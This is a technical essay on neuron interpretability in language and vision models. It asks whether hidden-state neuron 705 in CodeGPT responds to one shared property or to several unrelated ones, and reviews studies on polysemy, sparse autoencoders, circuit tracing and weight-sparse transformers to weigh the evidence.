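### Did the Java model start from GPT-2?

The other argument for a text neuron was that CodeGPT-adapted started from GPT-2 and might have kept a neuron for ordinary text. This argument probably fails for the Java neuron, 5:305. CodeGPT's developers released two versions of the model, one trained from scratch on code and another, called "adapted", that started from GPT-2. The 2024 paper doesn't call its Java model adapted, lists only Java as its training data and doesn't mention GPT-2 as a starting point. It also explains the similarity between layers by saying that both CodeGPT models "were only trained on monolingual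 pretraining data".

That wording doesn't quite settle the matter, because the 2023 paper also describes its CodeGPT model as trained only on Python, even though it states elsewhere that the model started from GPT-2. The wording may therefore refer only to the code that each model saw. But the 2024 paper doesn't use the GPT-2 argument for neuron 305, and nothing else in the paper supports it.

### How far does depth shift the odds?

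Bayes' rule gives a rough limit on what the layer number can contribute:

odds after = odds before × P(layer 7 | text neuron) / P(layer 7 | other neuron)

Suppose other neurons are spread evenly over the thirteen vectors, from the embedding (layer 0) to layer 12. The table gives the factor by which the odds change under several assumptions about where text neurons occur.

| Text neurons per layer | Factor for layer 7 | Factor for layer 5 |
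|---|---|---|
| Only in layers 7 to 12 | 2.17 | 0 |
| Twice as common in layers 7 to 12 as below | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| Equally common everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Half as common in layers 7 to 12 as below | 0.65 | 1.30 |

If someone gave the text reading of neuron 705 a probability of 10 per cent before knowing its layer, the most favourable assumption would raise it to 19 per cent. But the same assumption would rule out neuron 305 as a text neuron, because it is in layer 5. The milder assumption in the second row raises the probability for 705 to only 13 per cent and still weakens the case for 305.

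The true factor is probably close to 1. The Arabic studies found fewer shared neurons in the middle layers than in the bottom layers, and the middle-layer neurons in Pythia respond to contexts, not to a property like "text". Depth counts slightly against two other explanations, since superposition seems heaviest in the first quarter of the layers, at least among MLP neurons, and the influence of word form tends to weaken with depth. But an arbitrary choice of axes was already the default explanation for a hidden-state neuron, and knowing that the neuron is in layer 7 doesn't change how plausible it is.

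## Can controlled inputs separate a shared property from unrelated ones?

Top words, probe weights and layer numbers do not establish what neuron 705 responds to. Researchers can test this more directly by writing inputs for the purpose. Suppose a researcher suspects that the neuron responds to tokens that look like English words. Renaming the variable `severity` to `sv` removes that property but keeps the class, because `sv` is still a NAME. Putting `severity` in quotation marks changes the class to STRING but keeps the word. If the researcher is right, the renaming should lower the activation and the quotation marks should make little difference.

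To rule out a mixture of unrelated properties, an experiment must also show that the same change has a similar effect in every class. If abbreviating words lowers the activation by a similar amount in names and in strings, one property can explain both responses. If it lowers the activation only in names, the neuron must respond to strings for some other reason.

A test with controlled inputs can only examine a property that somebody has thought of, so a negative result counts against that property but doesn't rule out others the tokens might share.

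### Cats, cars and "sleekness"

The best-known claim that a neuron's inputs have nothing in common is about neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) deny that it detects "some subtle shared feature". They base this on feature visualization, a technique that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting images contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate parts.

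Synthesised images are better evidence than a list of top photographs. If a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, we can't tell whether the neuron responds to the cat or the sofa, but everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation. Parts that look separate may still share a property, though. The same essay describes a dog-head detector that combines one pathway for heads facing left with another for heads facing right. We see these as versions of one thing because we have a name for it, and a shared property without a name would be much easier to miss.

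An explainer by AISafety.info considers whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars might be detecting "sleekness". If so, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it, and some should appear in images synthesised to maximise its activation. The explainer says that experiments on neurons like this one produced only cats and cars. That counts against sleekness, but showing the neuron pictures of snakes would be a stronger test, because the synthesised images might leave out things that activate it more weakly.

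Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors more thoroughly, using synthetic curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. Each neuron responded only to curves near its own orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As they rotated natural images, one detector's response gradually faded while the response of the detector for the next orientation grew. These tests vary one property in small steps, and it is hard to create such steps between an image of a cat and an image of a car.

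The synthesised images themselves may also be unreliable. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) synthesised images for the output classes of the same network and compared the activations they produced with those from natural images. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a synthesised cat and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as dissimilar as those for photographs of two different classes. They also proved that, without strong assumptions about a neuron, knowing which inputs maximise and minimise its activation is almost no help in predicting its response to other inputs.

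Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend synthesised images for exploring a neuron but not for confirming what it does. Their comparison used units in the last layer, so it doesn't directly concern neuron 4e:55. A shared property still seems unlikely for that neuron, because whiskers and car fronts are such specific triggers, but the images don't rule one out.

### Same word or same meaning?

Controlled inputs can also reveal a shared property where researchers had assumed unrelated ones. A neuron that is active for "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may be responding to the word itself rather than to two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how often this happens.

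They took 407 English nouns and verbs from a collection in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. For each word, they chose two clearly different meanings and 5 to 15 sentences for each meaning. They then paired the sentences, varying whether the word was the same and whether the meaning was the same. For each pair, they compared MLP neuron activations at the target word using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

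The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.80 ("bank" and "bank", both for money) | 0.60 ("bank" for money, "bank" of a river) |
| Different word | 0.30 ("bank" and "lender") | 0.10 ("bank" and "dance") |

The lexical contribution ratio compares the effect of sharing only the word with that of sharing only the meaning:

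R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Here R = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.43. A positive ratio means a shared word makes the activations more alike than a shared meaning does.

Suppose that sharing a word adds w to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds m, and sharing both adds w + m. Then the ratio is R = (w − m) / (w + m), which is 0 if word and meaning matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. In the example, w is 0.5 and m is 0.2, so the word accounts for 71 per cent of the combined effect. R is 0.43, which is easy to misread as that percentage.

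In all nine models tested (110 million to 70 billion parameters), a shared word produced more similar activations than a shared meaning. In the smallest GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the two effects add, as assumed, a shared word mattered about 6.5 times as much as a shared meaning in the first layer and 1.8 times as much in the last. Most of the fall came by the fifth layer, and the ratio then stayed between 0.40 and 0.46 through the eleventh.

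Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated the ratio for GPT-2's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and got 0.71. They conclude that the word-form effect isn't just inherited from the input, because the first layer's ratio is higher. But it is only 0.02 higher, and every later layer's ratio is below 0.71. In BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, even the first layer's ratio is below the embeddings' ratio. The simpler explanation is that the model's representations start with the word's form and gradually come to reflect its meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, likewise found that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish a word's meanings.

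The comparison also favours word form, which is hard to avoid because two occurrences of "bank" have exactly the same form, while two synonyms have only approximately the same meaning. With perfect synonyms, the gap between the two conditions would presumably be smaller. The result therefore shows that word form strongly influences these activations, but not exactly how much more than meaning does.

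The ratio also depends on the data. On Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, GPT-2's values were 0.98 in the first layer and 0.57 in the last. It also depends on the assumption that the effects add up. Departures from that assumption were below 0.04 in every model, but the largest model's similarities were only 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, so its ratio could change considerably. The order of the two similarities doesn't depend on the assumption.

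### Neurons that are blind to meaning

The ratio describes thousands of neurons together. To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa took the difference between a neuron's mean activations for a word's two meanings and divided it by the standard deviation within each meaning. A neuron counts as sense-selective for that word if the result is above 2, and as sense-blind if it is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than the median.

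In GPT-2, fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer were sense-selective, and some of these may have qualified by chance. If activations are normally distributed and there are only five sentences per meaning, about 1.3 per cent of neurons with no preference would pass the threshold. With ten sentences per meaning, which is close to the study's average, about 0.03 per cent would pass.

Probes trained to identify a word's meaning from each group of neurons gave very different results:

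| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy for meaning |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91% |
| Random | 69% |
| Sense-blind | 42% |

All three groups identified the word itself with about 85 per cent accuracy. The sense-blind neurons therefore carried information about the word, but apparently none about which meaning applied.

The contrast between 91 and 42 per cent may be exaggerated. Each probe was trained on all but one sentence and tested on the one left out. If the same sentences were also used to select the neurons, that selection would partly account for both the selective group's high accuracy and the blind group's score below 50 per cent. The blind group could score below 50 per cent because, when two classes have nearly equal means, leaving out one sentence moves its class's mean away from it, so the probe tends to assign the sentence to the other class.

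Another experiment in the same paper suggests that sense-blind neurons carry some information about meaning. For the 20 Wikipedia nouns, the meaning was identified with 89.8 per cent accuracy using sense-selective neurons and 83.6 per cent using sense-blind ones. The groups were defined differently in this experiment, with the top quarter of neurons counted as selective, and high scores are easier to reach if one meaning of a word is much more common than the others. Still, a neuron that shows no clear preference on its own can contribute to a group that does.

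To see whether the model uses these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced their activations with the average over the dataset, in all layers at once. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. These are the results for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group:

| Neurons replaced | Selective for A | Selective for B | Sense-blind | Random |
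|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for meaning A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for meaning B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Difference between the two | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On average, replacing selective neurons had an effect 6.6 times as specific to one meaning as replacing blind neurons. Most of that difference comes from the neurons selective for meaning B. Replacing the neurons selective for meaning A changed the perplexity for meaning A by 0.55, while replacing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the other direction.

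The advantage also shrinks in larger models. Replacing selective neurons altered the predictions three to five times as much as replacing sense-blind or random ones in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion. The intervention supports a distinction between selective and sense-blind neurons, but it doesn't show that sense-blind neurons are more important than random ones, or that the model relies on them for word form.

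The study does not suggest that most apparent mixtures are word detectors. About 57 per cent of pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form, but such pairs were common because the inputs consisted of words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer lost the label, and the average across all layers was 10.4 per cent. They call the correction conservative because it covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

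The inputs that activate a text neuron can share a property without sharing an abstract concept. For example, if a neuron responds to both meanings of "bank", the shared property may be only the sequence of letters.

### Surface cues that pass for concepts

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. In GPT-2 and a Pythia model, Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 per cent of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its meanings. Making the list four times as long made little difference in GPT-2.

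These autoencoders read GPT-2's hidden states, so this part of the study is closer to neuron 705 than the rest is. One feature did not distinguish between the meanings of 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form, but a feature can be insensitive to meaning without detecting a word form. This one can't be detecting one particular word, and it may respond to something so broad that the choice of word hardly matters.

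A more complete test changes the surface cue and the abstract property separately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step solutions from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that activated it most strongly into ordinary text, which added the surface cue but no reasoning.

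In the main experiments, 45 to 90 of each 100 features became more active, counting effects as weak as 0.2 standard deviations. Counting only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range was 23 to 66. Many of the supposed reasoning features were evidently sensitive to particular words or phrases.

Ma and colleagues asked another language model to write two kinds of counterexample for 248 of the features on which the inserted words had little effect. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its previous maximum. The other was a paraphrase that preserved the reasoning but reduced the activation to below 5 per cent of that maximum. They classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

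This standard is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind, so a feature could fail even if it tracked reasoning fairly well in ordinary text. The method for selecting features would also favour any common phrase in the solutions. The study therefore doesn't rule out features that represent reasoning, but it gives a usable way to tell surface properties from abstract ones. A response to a surface property should persist when the meaning or role changes and disappear when the form changes, while a response to an abstract property should do the opposite.

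### From English words to Python tokens

In code, the role of a token may matter more than these English results suggest. Wilam identified the 5 per cent of MLP neurons that respond most to each construct and compared these sets. In Python, `for` can begin a loop or appear inside a comprehension, an expression that builds a collection in one line. The sets for these two roles overlapped by about 25 per cent, and the overlap was similar for the two roles of `if`.

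He also compared `for` loops at the start of a line with indented ones. The model's tokenizer treats the indented `for` as a different token, and the two tokens have almost unrelated embeddings. Their neurons still overlapped by 49 per cent, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance and 87 per cent between two sets of prompts for the same loop.

So two different tokens in the same role overlapped more than the same token in two different roles, the reverse of the result for English words. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Wilam subtracts the token's response in other roles, which removes much of the word-form effect by design. The two versions of `for` also have the same letters, so similar spelling could account for part of the overlap.

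CodeGPT-adapted started from GPT-2 and has the dimensions of the smallest version, so it probably began with the same weights in which the English study found a strong influence of word form. Later training on Python may have changed this. More importantly, the effect of a repeated word can't explain the list for neuron 705, because its five words are all different. The relevant surface properties would be broader, such as length, lower-case letters or a leading space.

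Some of these are easier to test in code than in English. Renaming a variable leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the test doesn't need imperfect synonyms. Moving the same letters from a name to a string is just as easy, although the added quotation marks may change how the tokenizer splits the text.

Keywords are the difficult case because Python fixes their spelling. An abbreviated `except` is no longer a keyword. A researcher could compare `except` with a short keyword such as `if`, but the two also have different jobs in a program. Even if 705 responded to word-like names and strings but not to their abbreviations, it might respond to `except` for a different reason.

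If the axes of the hidden state are arbitrary, many of its 768 coordinates might respond correctly when a researcher renames a variable. Neuron 705 would then be of special interest only if it responded more strongly or more consistently than random directions in the same layer.

Controlled inputs can show whether a neuron responds to text or to anything that isn't a number, which labels for the four token classes cannot. A neuron that responds to anything except numbers should respond about equally to `severity` and `sv`, while a neuron for word-like tokens should respond more to `severity`.

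## Do the classes share causes and effects inside the model?

Unlike tests with controlled inputs, comparing the classes inside the model doesn't require a researcher to guess what property the classes might share. The researcher can check whether names, keywords and strings raise neuron 705 through the same lower units and weights, and whether later layers use a high value of the neuron in the same way whichever class produced it.

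### Tracing what activates a neuron

For a hidden-state neuron, much of the comparison of causes is simple addition, because its value is a running total. The amount mᵢ that layer i's feed-forward block adds to neuron 705 is itself a sum over the block's MLP neurons:

mᵢ = Σ (activation of MLP neuron j × weight from j to coordinate 705) + constant

For any token, one can therefore list how much each MLP neuron contributed. In this invented example, two neurons have the same value for a name and a keyword but get it in different ways:

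| Neuron and token | From lower unit A | From lower unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P, `severity` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron P, `except` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron Q, `severity` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron Q, `except` | 0 | 3 | 3 |

P and Q would have the same top-token list. The contributions suggest that P responds to something the two words share, while Q may just add up two unrelated signals.

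Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for 705, but vision researchers have used the idea to split neurons. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each feature of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, meaning its own set of lower units that activate the neuron. They take the 100 images on which a neuron is most active and calculate, for each image, what every unit in the layer below contributed:

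contribution of unit i = activation of unit i × ∂(neuron's activation) / ∂(activation of unit i)

Then they sort the 100 lists of contributions into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists together.

They tried this on three image classifiers. One neuron split into a group of lipsticks and a group of boars. To check the splits more broadly, they cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how similar the crops were. Grouping by contributions produced more uniform groups than grouping by the layer's activations. The activations reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, two relevant images can have very different activations because one also contains an aeroplane. The same problem would arise in code, where the vectors for `except` and `severity` differ in many ways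 unrelated to 705.

But k-means returns two groups whether or not there are two circuits. Even when a single bell-shaped distribution is cut in the middle, values from different halves are on average 2.4 times as far apart as values from the same half. Another neuron in the study responded to white spots, and the method separated spots on dark round objects from spots on birds' wings, which looks like one property in two settings. For a text neuron, a more informative test would be whether the contributions differ more between names and keywords than between two sets of names.

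A unit that responds to porcupines and dogs may respond to something they have in common, or it may encode them separately. The same two possibilities exist for text neurons. Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan reason in *Subnetworks and Superposition* that if the unit responds to a common property, its responses to the two animals should be very difficult to separate.

A course project at Brown University tested this on AlexNet, an older image classifier, using a unit that responded to both dogs and stripes. The project left the network's weights unchanged but trained masks that could switch them off. Training favoured masks that kept the unit active on one group of images, kept it inactive on others, and used few weights. The masks consistently kept only 3 to 7 per cent of the network. The unit's activations for dogs and stripes overlapped in the full network but were clearly separated under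 the mask for dogs.

Anand and colleagues see strong evidence for separate encoding. I am more cautious, because training rewards the mask for separating the images, which differ in many ways that may not matter to the intact unit. Training masks to separate two halves of the same group, such as two breeds of dog, would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one. It does report that the masks sometimes changed the unit's response to images outside the training set.

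### Splitting a neuron by its inputs or its descriptions

Other methods separate the inputs that activate a neuron without using its input weights. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the MLP neurons of a six-layer language model. They took ten text examples that strongly activated a neuron and removed earlier context as long as at least half of the activation remained. Next, they replaced the remaining tokens one at a time to find which mattered, and tried likely substitutes for those that did. They combined the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context in which each does so.

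One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, one each for a Dutch phrase (variations on "de betrokken"), an English phrase ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish phrase ("kollegers berättigade"). Foote and colleagues treat such separate parts as a typical sign of polysemanticity, and these phrases have no obvious shared property.

The graphs match exact tokens, however, so tokens that share only an abstract property can also end up in separate parts. A neuron for word-like tokens might have unconnected entries for `optional`, `tuple` and `except`. The paper describes a neuron that responds to many apparently unrelated tokens when they repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. A list of its top words would look like a random mixture, although one property explains them all. Programs repeat their variable names constantly, so repetition is also a possible explanation for 705.

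The graphs are least reliable in later layers, where an abstract property seems most likely. Foote and colleagues used the graphs to predict when a neuron would be active on new text. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect result. The average score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead splits a language model's descriptions of a neuron. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations from the texts that activate the neuron most, then breaks them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python code comments". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and GPT-4o refines one description per group over up to five rounds. Another model uses each description to predict the neuron's activations, and the score is the correlation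 between predicted and real values.

They applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Groups per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

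The number of groups can exceed the number of unrelated properties. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so the three could easily be one property at different levels of detail.

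Something similar happened with a neuron that responds to code. It was active on "Select" in a scripting command and on "fields" and "part" in web addresses that request data. One of GPT-4o's first drafts suggested that these all determine which data a program should return. After the splitting and clustering, the neuron had separate descriptions for accessing fields, for particular keywords, and for function names with their parameters. If NeuronScope processed a real text neuron this way, it might well separate the names from the keywords and lose the property they share.

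### One property can have several causes

Even a perfect map of the causes would not always show whether the classes share a property. Foote and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that responds to imports of common Python packages. They suggest that such a neuron could simply combine several earlier neurons that each respond to one package. The contributions would then be completely different for each package, as for neuron Q in the table, but "imports a common package" would still be a good description of the neuron. The dog-head detector in InceptionV1 is similar, with separate pathways for heads facing left and right.

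The opposite error is also possible. Neuron P gets its value for both words from unit A, but A may itself respond to two unrelated features. The mixture in P would then come from lower in the network, and tracing the causes one layer back, as Dreyer and colleagues do, would make P look as if it had a single meaning.

Looking at how later layers use the neuron can help with both problems. If they respond the same way to a high value whether a name or a keyword produced it, the model treats the two cases as equivalent, even if it computed the values differently.

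### Do later layers use the neuron in the same way?

The best test of this kind on hidden-state neurons comes from research on grammar. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons that help a model match a verb to its subject. Multilingual BERT, one of the models they studied, has 9,984 neurons, the same number as CodeGPT.

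Take the sentence "The doctor near the cars observes it" with the verb hidden. Mueller and colleagues first calculate how strongly the model prefers the wrong form:

y = P(observe) / P(observes)

They then change "doctor" to "doctors", note the new value of one neuron, and put that value into the model while it processes the original sentence. All the other neurons keep their original values. The neuron's indirect effect is the relative change in y, averaged over many sentences:

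indirect effect = average of (y after − y before) / y before

For example, if y rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.5. A positive effect means that the neuron carries information about grammatical number that the model uses to choose the right verb.

They ranked the neurons separately for several sentence structures. In some, the verb directly follows the subject ("The athlete investigates"). In others, a phrase such as "behind the bikes" or a relative clause comes between them. In English, the overlap between the top 30 neurons for each structure was relatively high and statistically significant. Two random sets of 30 would share only 0.09 neurons on average, with an 8.6 per cent chance of sharing any.

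An above-chance overlap could still have explanations other than grammar. A few coordinates of a hidden state are very large, and changing one of them might disturb almost any prediction, so these neurons could rank near the top for every structure without having anything to do with grammar. Frequent word pairs are another possible explanation, since a model could predict "investigates" after "athlete" because the two words often appeared together in its training data.

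Mueller and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on predictions that don't depend on agreement. One baseline used common word pairs, such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". Others used plausible combinations, such as a red apple and a square television. The top neurons for these predictions had no overlap, or almost none, with the agreement neurons, so the agreement neurons are unlikely to be general-purpose. A randomly initialised model also showed almost no overlap.

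A low overlap with a baseline is informative only if the baseline's top 30 neurons are reliable. Different word pairs may depend on different neurons, in which case the average over many pairs could be little more than noise. Redundancy, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, is another complication, because several shared neurons might be one coordinate in neighbouring layers. They say their results are not conclusive evidence of neurons specialised in syntax.

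The baselines also don't include random directions. If the model represents the subject's number along the same direction in its vector space for every structure, then the neurons closest to that direction, out of the 9,984, will have the largest effects in every structure. The same would be true of 9,984 random directions. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the structures share a representation, but weaker evidence that individual neurons have a special role in it.

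Adapting the test to token classes would be harder. After `except`, a model might predict the name of an error or a colon, while after `'severity'` it might predict a closing bracket. A change in neuron 705 could therefore affect different predictions in the two cases even if the next layer used the neuron the same way. Comparing the effects on units in later layers would be better than comparing the effects on predicted tokens. Switching the neuron off, as others did with context neurons and sense-selective neurons, can show how much each class depends on it but not whether the classes depend on it for the same reason.

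A stricter test exchanges values between classes. The method called causal scrubbing requires that any two values that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable. If neuron 705 conveys to later layers only that a token is text, replacing its value for `except` with its value for `severity` should make little difference to the model's output. The exchange is informative only if the two values differ enough to begin with.

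### The quote detector

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced both causes and effects for one pair of Python tokens. They trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each MLP neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the hidden state, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. An arbitrary choice of axes is therefore much less likely to explain a mixed neuron in these models than in CodeGPT.

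One of their tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening is a single token that combines a bracket with a quotation mark, either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. The first feed-forward block reads the embedding of the opening token and writes to two coordinates of the hidden state. Coordinate 985 is positive for both `("` and `('`, and the researchers call it a "quote detector". Coordinate 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, and they call it a "quote type classifier".
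2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks back over the earlier tokens. It uses the quote detector as its key, the quantity that determines how much attention each token gets.
3. The head uses the quote type classifier as its value, the quantity that it copies from the tokens it attends to.
4. The copied value is positive or negative depending on the opening token, and this raises the probability of the matching closing token.

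The share of attention that a token gets is exp(q × key), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Here q is the query, which comes from the last token and is roughly constant in this circuit. With q = 1 and invented numbers for a context of ten tokens, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Key (quote detector) | Share of attention | Value (quote type classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
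| Opening token, if it is `("` | 5 | 0.94 | +1 |
| Opening token, if it is `('` | 5 | 0.94 | −1 |
| Each of the nine other tokens | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |

The head's output is 0.94 for a double quotation mark and −0.94 for a single one. Coordinate 985 has the same effect for both tokens, since it directs attention to where the string began. Coordinate 460 has opposite effects for the two tokens, so it is a switch neuron, although its top-token list would make it look like a detector of double quotation marks.

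The quote detector's use in layer 10 is a better reason than its causes to say that it represents one property. The two opening tokens have separate embeddings that the first block has to combine, so judged by its causes alone, the detector might look like a neuron that adds up two unrelated tokens.

Gao and colleagues tested the circuit by fixing every other part of the model at its average value. The circuit's 12 units and 9 connections still performed the task almost perfectly. Removing the circuits for their tasks while leaving the rest of each model intact sharply reduced performance. The researchers acknowledge that fixing units at their average is an imperfect test, and that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

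The circuit also covers only one task, for which its four main components use 9 of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. On general Python code, some of the units the researchers examined had exactly one meaning and others didn't, so the name "quote detector" may be too narrow. Both opening tokens also begin a string, which makes them much more alike than a name and a keyword.

### Does the 2026 reanalysis contradict this?

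In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) re-examined one of these sparse code models one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was "the token is `import` or `from`".

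To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means the weight is needed only where the rule applies. The reverse test keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply, and its result is called "inverse". A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it must be at least 0.75. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that covered every token would have perfect recovery and explain nothing.

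About 15 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights in the code model had a rule that passed reliably on new text, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

The most useful example here is an MLP neuron that responds mainly to numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, each with its own rule. Some matter for one-digit numbers, others for numbers with two or three digits. Judged by its causes, the neuron would look like a mixture of several detectors, although "number" describes its activations well. This is direct evidence from a Python model that a neuron can respond to one property through several different inputs.

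Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report "look-back-dependent functions" in the circuit that closes strings, meaning that whether a weight matters can depend on earlier tokens. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' account of the quote detector, which describes what the units respond to and how the attention head uses them. Even if a weight mattered for only one type of quotation mark, the detector could still be shared, because each opening token could reach it through a different weight. The accounts would conflict if the attention head treated the detector's value differently for the two tokens.

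The reanalysis is also poorly suited to testing such a circuit. The language model is given only eight tokens on either side of each affected position, and its rules rarely depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. They can't easily express a condition like "inside an open string", so a weight with that role might count as uninterpretable. The rules also don't describe what a weight computes.

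### From sparse models back to CodeGPT

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues found a closer parallel to a text neuron. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between the two models' hidden states. One coordinate of the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. A line such as `if severity == "high":` contains a keyword, a name and a string, and the coordinate should be negative for all three because they share the property of being in a line that has to end in a colon.

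The researchers also tested how the coordinate affects the model's output. They gave the model code ending in `return True`, where a new line should come next, and moved the coordinate towards its value after `while True`, where a colon should come next. Translating this change into the dense model raised its probability of a colon. The same procedure with a coordinate for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

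The dense model therefore seems to represent both properties, but not necessarily in single neurons. The bridge can turn a change in one coordinate of the sparse model into changes in many coordinates of the dense one. CodeGPT is also a dense model, so neuron 705 could be one of many coordinates that a shared property affects.

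## What follow-up study would settle the question?

Sharma and colleagues suggested several further experiments in 2023 and added more in 2024. The suggestions were for code models in general, not neuron 705. None of the experiments would distinguish a shared property from unrelated ones on its own, but some are good starting points.

### What the authors proposed

Their most direct suggestion was to create more selectivity-guided tasks, which would use other sets of labels that a probe can't learn by memorising words. For neuron 705, the obvious labels would be "English word" and "not an English word". If the neuron also ranked high in this task, that would give some support to the idea that it is a text neuron. But the probe's ranking still wouldn't show whether the neuron responds to one property or several, and selectivity is a property of the probe rather than the neuron.

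They also considered masking NAME tokens, so that a probe has to infer their class from the surrounding code. They meant this as another defence against memorising, but it could also show whether neuron 705 depends on a name's letters or on its role. If its activation stayed high where the name was hidden, "looks like a word" would be the wrong description.

Masking is awkward with CodeGPT, because the model was trained to predict the next token, without masks. A researcher could instead replace every name with the same placeholder, such as `x`, or read neuron 705 one token earlier, when the model has to predict a name that isn't yet in its input. Either test would cover only names, but the open question is what names have in common with keywords and strings.

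Both versions of the paper propose tasks of different granularity, which would split the classes more finely or merge them. This is probably the most useful proposal, because neuron 705 supposedly responds to "text", which would be a merged class.

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues planned to look for concepts without preset labels, and in 2025 they did so by clustering whole token vectors. The tokens in some clusters shared a surface form, such as variable names that end in 1 (`tab1`, `sum1`, `ans1`). Those in other clusters shared a function, such as `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. In about a third of the clusters in CodeBERT's last layer, the tokens had a common prefix.

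They also renamed identifiers and compared the clusters before and after. The average overlap, measured as the number of tokens in both clusters divided by the number in either, was about 0.67. For two clusters of equal size, about four in five members stayed the same. Spelling therefore affects these clusters but doesn't determine them.

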